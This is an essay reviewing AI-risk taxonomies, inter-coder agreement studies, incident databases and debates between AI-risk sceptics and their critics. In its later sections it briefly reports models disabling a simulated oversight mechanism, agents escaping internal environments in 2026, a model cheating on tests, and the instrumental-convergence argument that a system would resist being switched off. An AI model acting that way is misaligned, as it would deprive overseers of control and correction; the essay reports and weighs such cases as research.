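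### How often coders agree

The slashes mark places where readers could disagree. Several research teams have measured how often coders do.

The highest agreement comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected news articles about AI from 27 countries and had the language model GPT-4o summarise each negative impact they described. Two of the researchers then independently sorted 1,060 summaries using the AIR taxonomy, which draws its categories from eight government and 16 company policies. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.97. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

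The design made high agreement easier to reach. The two coders worked from short summaries of one impact each, not from whole articles. When a summary fitted none of the existing categories, they set it aside and looked for a new category, and they kept revising the new definitions. They added 16 categories, including environmental risks, existential risks and over-reliance on AI. By the end, they were applying definitions they had developed together from these same summaries.

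Allaham and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the written definitions and compared its answers with their own. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a category's items the model found with the share of its choices that were right. GPT-4o averaged only 0.60 across the categories, even after they merged the detailed categories into 12 broad ones. They judged 155 of its 1,060 answers plainly wrong. Many of the other mismatches were plausible alternatives, which suggests that the two researchers shared conventions missing from the definitions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might follow the definitions better.

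### Responses to incidents

Agreement was lower in a study of what organisations do after an AI system fails. The study started from a taxonomy of planned safety measures by Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They had extracted 831 measures from 13 documents, including government guidance, standards and proposed laws, and sorted all but 16 into 23 subcategories under four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. They had also tried grouping the measures by the risk each one addresses, but more measures fitted a scheme that combined the AI system's life cycle with the measure's target.

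Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, compared this taxonomy with events. They took 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, with one news article for each, and had a language model extract the reported responses. It found some in 6,902 entries. Many kinds of response had no clear place in the 2025 taxonomy, so they enlarged it from four categories to eight and from 23 subcategories to 32. The new categories are:

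- corrective and restrictive actions, such as switching off a feature;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's order;
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation;
- avoidance and denial, as when a company rejects responsibility.

At least one of the nine added subcategories appeared in 77 to 81 per cent of the classified records, depending on the database. The 2025 taxonomy reasonably omits these subcategories because its sources advise organisations on what to plan, which would not include being sued or denying a fault. The enlarged version classifies everything people did after an incident, whether or not it reduced the risk. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that lawsuits and fines are more readily reported in the news than repairs inside a company, so the shares describe only public responses.

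Among the autumn events, California's order to Waymo is a regulatory action, a type that had no category of its own in 2025. The order covered only California, but Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market, and that wider pause is a restrictive action. Deezer's labels on AI-generated tracks fall under technical measures, which was already a category, while its refusal to pay royalties on fake plays fits better in the new financial category.

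To test consistency, two annotators independently labelled 300 records, giving each up to five subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If one chooses a lawsuit, compensation and an investigation, and the other chooses a lawsuit, an investigation and an incident report, they share two of four labels and the index is 0.5. Across all records, the annotators shared 931 of 1,417 labels, an index of 0.66. They chose exactly the same labels for 81 records, or 27 per cent.

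The same annotations have a pooled kappa of 0.76 when each of the 32 subcategories is treated as a separate yes-or-no decision. This is higher than the 27 per cent because kappa also counts it as agreement, after correcting for chance, when both people leave a label out. Kappa varied by subcategory and was only 0.17 for conflict-of-interest protections. The 27 per cent is more relevant to whether two people would describe an incident identically, while the pooled kappa is more relevant to totals over thousands of incidents, provided the subcategory in question is not one with low agreement.

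The annotators had the names of the subcategories and some general instructions, but not the researchers' detailed rules for borderline cases, such as the rule that distinguishes a shutdown from the recovery that follows it. People with full instructions might therefore apply the taxonomy better than the index of 0.66 indicates. But the test was also easier than real use, because the annotators worked from lists of responses that the language model had already extracted. In a separate check, 87 per cent of such extracted statements were faithful to the article.

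### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed children. For each one they recorded the harm and one main failure. Two team members coded the incidents separately, then settled their differences. In a random sample of 150 incidents used to measure agreement, alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure types, and Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for flags marking a plausible worst case.

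An alpha above 0.80 conventionally supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The coders agreed least where the boundaries between categories are disputed. They had trouble separating breaches of a setting's norms from breaches of regulations, and improper use from malicious use. For example, an app for teenagers that talks about sex with a 13-year-old could easily breach both norms and regulations.

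This makes any ranking of the detailed categories less reliable than the finding that deployment failures outnumber model faults. Breaches of norms were the most common failure, with 398 incidents, compared with 227 for breaches of regulations. Moving incidents between the two could change that ranking, but it wouldn't change the total for the larger group that contains both, failures in how people deploy and govern AI. That group has 779 incidents, against 196 for faults in the model itself. Improper use and malicious use also belong to a single group, so moving incidents between them wouldn't change its total either.

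The rule of one main failure per incident forces some difficult choices. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure of the model, but they also note that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. A coder who thought the missing check was decisive would have classified the incident as a deployment failure instead. The Uber crash in Tempe raised the same issue, because it also combined a software fault with weak supervision.

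### Why authors' agreement says little about strangers

People who build a taxonomy together discuss the hard cases and remember what they decided, even if they never write it down. Suppose two authors privately agree to classify every mixed case as misuse. If 40 of 100 incidents are mixed and the rest are obvious, the authors will agree on all 100. Two strangers who have only the written definitions, and who each toss a coin for the mixed cases, will agree on about 20 of those 40, for a total of about 80 incidents. Readers couldn't detect this gap from the authors' perfect score.

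Authors also tend to adjust their definitions to fit the examples they are working with. A fairer test would give outsiders the written instructions, the original reports and incidents that weren't used to build the categories, but none of these studies did all three.

Two studies come closer for the AI Risk Repository. In one, *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for published evidence that a given risk applies to a given use of AI, such as unfair discrimination in a car's voice controls. Three experts judged 50 of its results on whether the scenario made sense, the evidence was relevant, and the software had read the evidence correctly. On average, two experts gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time, uncorrected for chance. Tirupathi and colleagues argue that equally informed experts can legitimately disagree about whether a risk applies, because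 the answer depends partly on which harms they think matter. If so, better definitions would reduce disagreement but not remove it.

The other study, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to assign the Repository's entries to its seven domains again. GPT-4o chose the same domain as the original coders 83 per cent of the time. That is a fairly good result, but choosing among the Repository's 24 subdomains is harder. A perfect match is impossible because some entries fit more than one domain. For example, one entry described the risk that AI-generated content could spread false information and discrimination and leak private data. The original coders put it under discrimination, and GPT-4o put it under misinformation.

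A taxonomy can be useless even if strangers mostly agree on how to apply it. In Critch and Russell's example, people would agree almost perfectly if they sorted harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day.

### What developers, researchers and news reports name

Rao and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the risks that different groups have in mind. For developers' views, they used model cards, the pages that describe AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The site had 461,181 model cards in July 2024. Of these, 14 per cent had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had not filled in the standard template. After removing copies and near-copies, they had a catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks.

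The developers' statements were compared with an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository, which had 967 entries, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. All three sets are sorted into the Repository's domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, plus AI system safety and failures | 81% | 40% | 51% |
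| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly write about problems they can see when testing a model, such as biased or inaccurate output. Researchers pay more attention to effects on society. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups neglect misuse and misinformation, especially fraud and manipulation, which make up 15 per cent of the incidents.

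For developers, the gap in misuse is too large to be explained by how the items were coded. One video model's card describes the risk as "outputs realistic faces", which is true but would not help anyone foresee a particular scam. Similarly, the maker of a music generator could warn that it produces convincing songs and still not think of royalty fraud.

The evidence about researchers is weaker. Human coders classified the Repository entries behind the 17 per cent figure, while GPT-4o classified the incidents behind the 22 per cent figure. When GPT-4o reclassified the Repository, it put 32 entries under misuse that the human coders had put elsewhere. That is about 3 per cent of the 967 entries, so using the same coder for both sets could remove more than half of the five-point gap, depending on how many entries GPT-4o moved out of misuse. The gap in misinformation is larger, and the 26 entries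 that GPT-4o added to that domain would not close it.

Researchers' lists can differ from recorded incidents without being wrong, because the Repository counts headings in classifications and an incident database counts events that a journalist could report. Rao and colleagues describe the researchers' attention to social and economic harm as forward-looking, because such harm develops slowly and is hard to trace to one system. The news study by Allaham and colleagues supports this. Economic risks appeared in about a quarter of the 16,312 articles they found that described negative impacts, but socioeconomic and environmental harm together account for only 4 per cent of the incidents, even though the incident database also relies on the press. Journalists write about job losses and unstable markets, but mostly as trends or fears, which do not qualify as incidents.

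## What the surveys offer readers who doubt the risks

Researchers list many harms that no incident database has recorded, so a reader can reasonably doubt them. Some people doubt the risks because they think AGI is a long way off. Others expect even advanced AI to be a tool without aims of its own, believe people could always switch it off, or think present harms matter more. A literature survey can supply premises, sources and objections for each dispute, but not the probability of a catastrophe.

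These doubts are common among experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers and engineers whether they agreed with nine statements. Of those who responded, 42 per cent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37 per cent that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, and 35 per cent that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. Catastrophic risks are generally overstated according to 43 per cent, but 77 per cent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since these two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, at least about a fifth must have held both views.

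### Objections collected by people who reject them

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected about 35 objections and sorted them into six groups. The largest group contains 13 technical objections, including the claims that superintelligence is impossible and that an AI system without a body cannot hurt anyone. The other groups cover priorities, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous points. He gives a short rebuttal to nearly every objection.

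Yampolskiy finds it hard to see how a "sharp mind" could study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, and he recommends education as the remedy for denial. He also acknowledges that he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished, and he suggests that juries of scientists from other fields could weigh the evidence.

Two years later, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) published a longer survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They distinguish denialism, which dismisses the dangers, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but questions its extent. But they sort the arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", so they have judged each objection before the reader gets to it.

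Both surveys are still useful as indexes, because their references lead to the doubters' own words. For example, the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. People who work on AI safety can also think a disaster is unlikely. In 2019 Rohin Shah, who later led Google DeepMind's paper on four areas of risk, put the chance that things would go well by default at 90 per cent.

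The rebuttals vary in quality. Yampolskiy defines denial partly as contradicting a "scientific consensus" on AI risk, and cites open letters with thousands of signatures. But when doubters point out that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that nobody can vote on facts. These positions are inconsistent, because if the number of experts who are worried counts as evidence, so does the number who are not.

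Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) are more careful in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They write out three popular arguments as numbered premises, so readers can see which step they dispute. They also note that doubters have mostly made their case in the press, on blogs and on social media, and rarely in academic papers. Swoboda and colleagues find all three arguments inadequate, and Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. Readers who want the strongest case for doubt should also read what doubters themselves have written.

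The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out several of these doubts at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did. In a follow-up that year, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they object to being called sceptics.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is another prominent doubter. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). The following month Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay in which he distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. A review that excludes commentaries, as the AI Risk Repository does, would leave out exchanges like this one.

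### Is AGI near?

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a common view that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterwards. A reader could accept the direction of each claim but doubt the speed and scale.

Literature surveys can supply forecasts, the definitions behind them and objections, such as Walsh's arguments against an intelligence explosion, but they cannot make the forecasts reliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, that their answers change with the wording of the question, and that optimists about the field may be overrepresented. In a 2025 questionnaire study, a quarter of the experts gave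 an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30 per cent. Experts who differ this much about a well-defined achievement are unlikely to be more reliable about AGI, which is harder to define.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different doubt, which forecasts of AI's abilities do not address. They think AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities advance rapidly, because people, organisations and laws have to adapt first. In their view, strict safety requirements already slow the use of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds by citing a major website that released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". This case shows that a large company can be reckless, but it is weak evidence about the tasks Narayanan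 and Kapoor had in mind, because a chatbot on a website faces much lighter rules than a medical device.

They also make a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the humans 0.26 points per question ahead. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

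### Would advanced AI have aims of its own?

One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has argued that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into machines.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give a system similar intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even without an instinct for survival. LeCun knew this argument and answered that engineers would have to be extremely talented to build such a robot and extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards.

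Pinker argued in 2018 that the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that intelligent people often behave badly, and that a system can competently pursue the wrong goal. The dispute is about whether good judgement comes with intelligence or developers have to add it separately.

Surveys give readers who doubt the risks evidence on both sides. Everitt and colleagues showed that the argument for self-protecting goals depends on three assumptions, some of which common training methods break. The International AI Safety Report, however, describes experiments in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. These results make it hard to maintain that AI systems can never act against their overseers. But the researchers had supplied the goal and stressed it heavily, so the experiments provide little evidence about what aims a system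 would have without such pressure, or how firmly it would hold them.

### Could people switch it off?

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI system trying to wipe them out and simply turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as part of a broader argument that people could change course at each of several checkpoints before a superintelligent system could destroy humanity. For that to happen, people would have to build the system, let it control the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to dangerous weapons, and then fail to shut it down.

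Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will face important choices but doubt the later checkpoints would work. By definition, a superintelligence would be much better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it could probably get resources without their help. This reply depends heavily on the definition. A system with all these abilities would be hard to stop, but a real system might be brilliant at programming and mediocre at persuasion.

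Yampolskiy's comparison with computer viruses needs fewer assumptions. A virus is not intelligent, yet nobody can simply turn it off once it has spread to many machines. Researchers can test whether an AI system could spread like that, although the Shallow Review found little work on this in 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer ordinary engineering to trying to give AI the right values. They recommend audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit, and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access it needs). In their 2025 guide they wrote that control of this kind "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped internal environments, which suggests that control is harder in practice than Narayanan and Kapoor thought. But the escapes don't show that these methods would fail if companies applied them thoroughly.

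A survey can describe these methods and the conditions under which a machine would accept being switched off, as Everitt and colleagues did in 2018, but it cannot show whether companies will use the methods properly ten years from now.

### Do present harms matter more?

The Distraction Argument, as Swoboda and colleagues call it, is that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, and focuses politicians on future systems, so bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy get less attention than they should.

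Swoboda and colleagues reply mostly with examples. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. This shows that politicians can act on present harms while other people discuss extinction, but not how much more they would have done without that discussion. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist, since cleaning bias out of training data, for instance, may do nothing about existential risk.

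Yampolskiy makes a more sweeping argument against people who think superintelligence is almost impossible. He suggests that even a tiny probability, multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe", outweighs their scepticism. If this argument worked, any imaginable threat to the universe, however poor the evidence for it, would take priority over every documented harm, and surveying the evidence would have little point.

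Surveys can show which harms have happened and roughly how many people they affected. How to weigh a certain harm to thousands of people against a possible harm to everyone depends partly on the reader's values, so surveys alone can't settle it. Readers can support safety research without answering that question, because some definitions of the field, such as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, don't refer to existential risk.

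### From premises to a probability

Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, has objected that every doomsday scenario depends on a long chain of conditions, and that failure at any point would prevent the disaster. His reasoning is correct for a single chain. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent per step, it falls to about 3 per cent. Two readers who accept the same list of steps from a survey could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of about ten.

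Shermer's objection doesn't account for the fact that there may be several chains, only one of which has to hold. If three independent routes to catastrophe each have a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 9 per cent. Surveys list routes well, but they rarely show whether the routes are independent, and many routes share a premise such as the arrival of AGI.

Expert estimates do not settle how large the risk is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, cites a 2023 questionnaire study in which AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for human extinction within 100 years. Individual answers ranged from almost zero to near certainty. The paper accepts that nobody has access to an "objective" probability, but treats expert estimates as useful for setting priorities. That is reasonable for deciding what to investigate, but a reader who wants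 to know the actual risk learns mainly that the experts disagree.

### What machine-learning researchers like to read

Even a good argument may fail to persuade people who doubt it. In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from people with papers at three large conferences, to rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers scored the materials from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative.

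Participants preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers. Blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the problem lists of 2016 and 2021, came first. More philosophical essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith came last, though people already concerned about AI tend to admire them. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear.

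Gates and Burns measured how much participants liked the texts, but not whether the texts changed anyone's opinion. Steinhardt's posts say little about AI risk until the last of the four, and one reader of the results remarked that an article on another subject could have won. Participants may have rated texts highly because they already agreed with them. A talk by Gates is some evidence against this, since it discussed existential risk throughout and still ranked near the top. But Gates was running the study and had not yet paid the participants, which may have made them rate the talk more generously.

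### Does doubt come from unfamiliarity?

Field measured people's opinions before and after a reading, and also asked how well they knew AI safety terms taken from the reviews by Everitt and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues. Of the 1,090 people sent the questionnaire, 111 responded, or about 10 per cent.

Of these respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. The study's abstract mistakenly states that only 21 per cent had heard of the term. The detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it "well" or "a fair amount", and that more had at least heard of it.

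People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in this opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Field nevertheless suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Yampolskiy held a similar view.

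The correlation could easily exist because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. People may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51 per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the name for this claim.

The safety researchers in Field's survey could also explain the result. Field's percentages for each profession fit a total of 86 answers, including eight from safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3. This gap produces a correlation of about −0.42 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. If most of the safety researchers knew instrumental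 convergence well, the correlation between being a safety researcher and being familiar with the concept would be perhaps 0.55. The product of the two correlations is −0.23, so these eight people could account for the whole result even if familiarity made no difference within either group. Field does not report the second correlation, so this is only a possibility.

Another of Field's comparisons holds up a little better. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Leaving out the safety researchers would raise the 15 per cent to roughly a quarter, which is still lower than 41 per cent but would rest on the answers of three or four people.

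The best test of cause and effect was an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings about technology or AI, and the fourth was a news article that did not discuss AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the last part of the questionnaire, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that a few minutes of reading will not change many doubters' minds.

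### A talk that changed some minds

A live event had a clearer effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed attendees at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

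Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 people did not change their answer. The largest shift was among the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

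Familiarity did not predict people's estimates before the talk, which counts against the view that doubt comes from ignorance. But the audience was unusual, since most people who chose to attend were already far more worried than the median AI researcher, who answered a similar question with 5 per cent in 2023. The study also had no control group, and the speaker was one of its authors. A doubter could reasonably conclude from the data either that the arguments are good or that newcomers are easy to sway when they hear mostly one side.

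None of these three studies asked participants to read a literature survey. One reader of the 2022 results suggested trying *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which would have been a natural choice because Hendrycks and colleagues wrote it for machine-learning researchers.

### The case against surveys as evidence

Doubters can also point out that the surveys' authors are not a neutral sample, since people who worry about AI are more likely to spend months cataloguing its dangers. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

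Swoboda and colleagues answer the point about industry by noting that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products. Yampolskiy adds that AI developers' careers and fortunes depend on finding AI safe. These replies show that both sides have interests, so readers have to judge the argument by the evidence rather than by motives. But selection also affects which evidence exists, because doubters seldom publish academic papers. Even a neutral reviewer who searched for such papers would find mostly the work of people who are concerned. The only good answer to this part of the objection is to include essays and other commentary.

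Readers may also mistake a long reference list for strong evidence. Fifty papers can repeat one thought experiment, just as the Repository's entries repeat the same risks. A good survey lets doubters follow the citations back to see whether they lead to fifty experiments or to one essay, without first having to find all fifty papers.

Doubters also complain that surveys put speculative and observed harms in one list. The Repository has categories for fraud, which is already common, and for AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. A reader who knows that the first is real may think the second is more likely than the evidence supports. An implausible entry may also lead a reader to dismiss the rest. Leaving out speculative harms would be worse, since a warning about human extinction has to come before it happens. The International AI Safety Report handles the problem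 better by describing the state of the evidence for each risk.

Yampolskiy thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe. This is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay for testing, and doubters could accept it. But it is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, so a survey that relies on it still has to provide some.

### Questions to ask about any survey

A doubter can get more from a survey by asking a few questions about it:

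- Which step of the argument does each source support? A paper showing that a model cheats on tests is evidence that training can go wrong, but not that people would be unable to shut the model down.
- Has the harm happened in ordinary use, have researchers produced it in an experiment, or has someone only argued that it could happen? If it was an experiment, what did the researchers tell the system to do?
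- How many of the sources are independent once papers by the same team and papers that repeat an earlier argument count as one?
- Could a well-argued case that the risk is small have met the inclusion criteria? If not, its absence means nothing.
- Do the authors present objections in the words of people who hold them, and do their replies address the strongest version?
- If the survey gives a probability, whose estimate is it, over what period, and on what assumptions about how governments and companies will respond?
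- What result would have led the authors to call the risk smaller, and has anyone looked for it?
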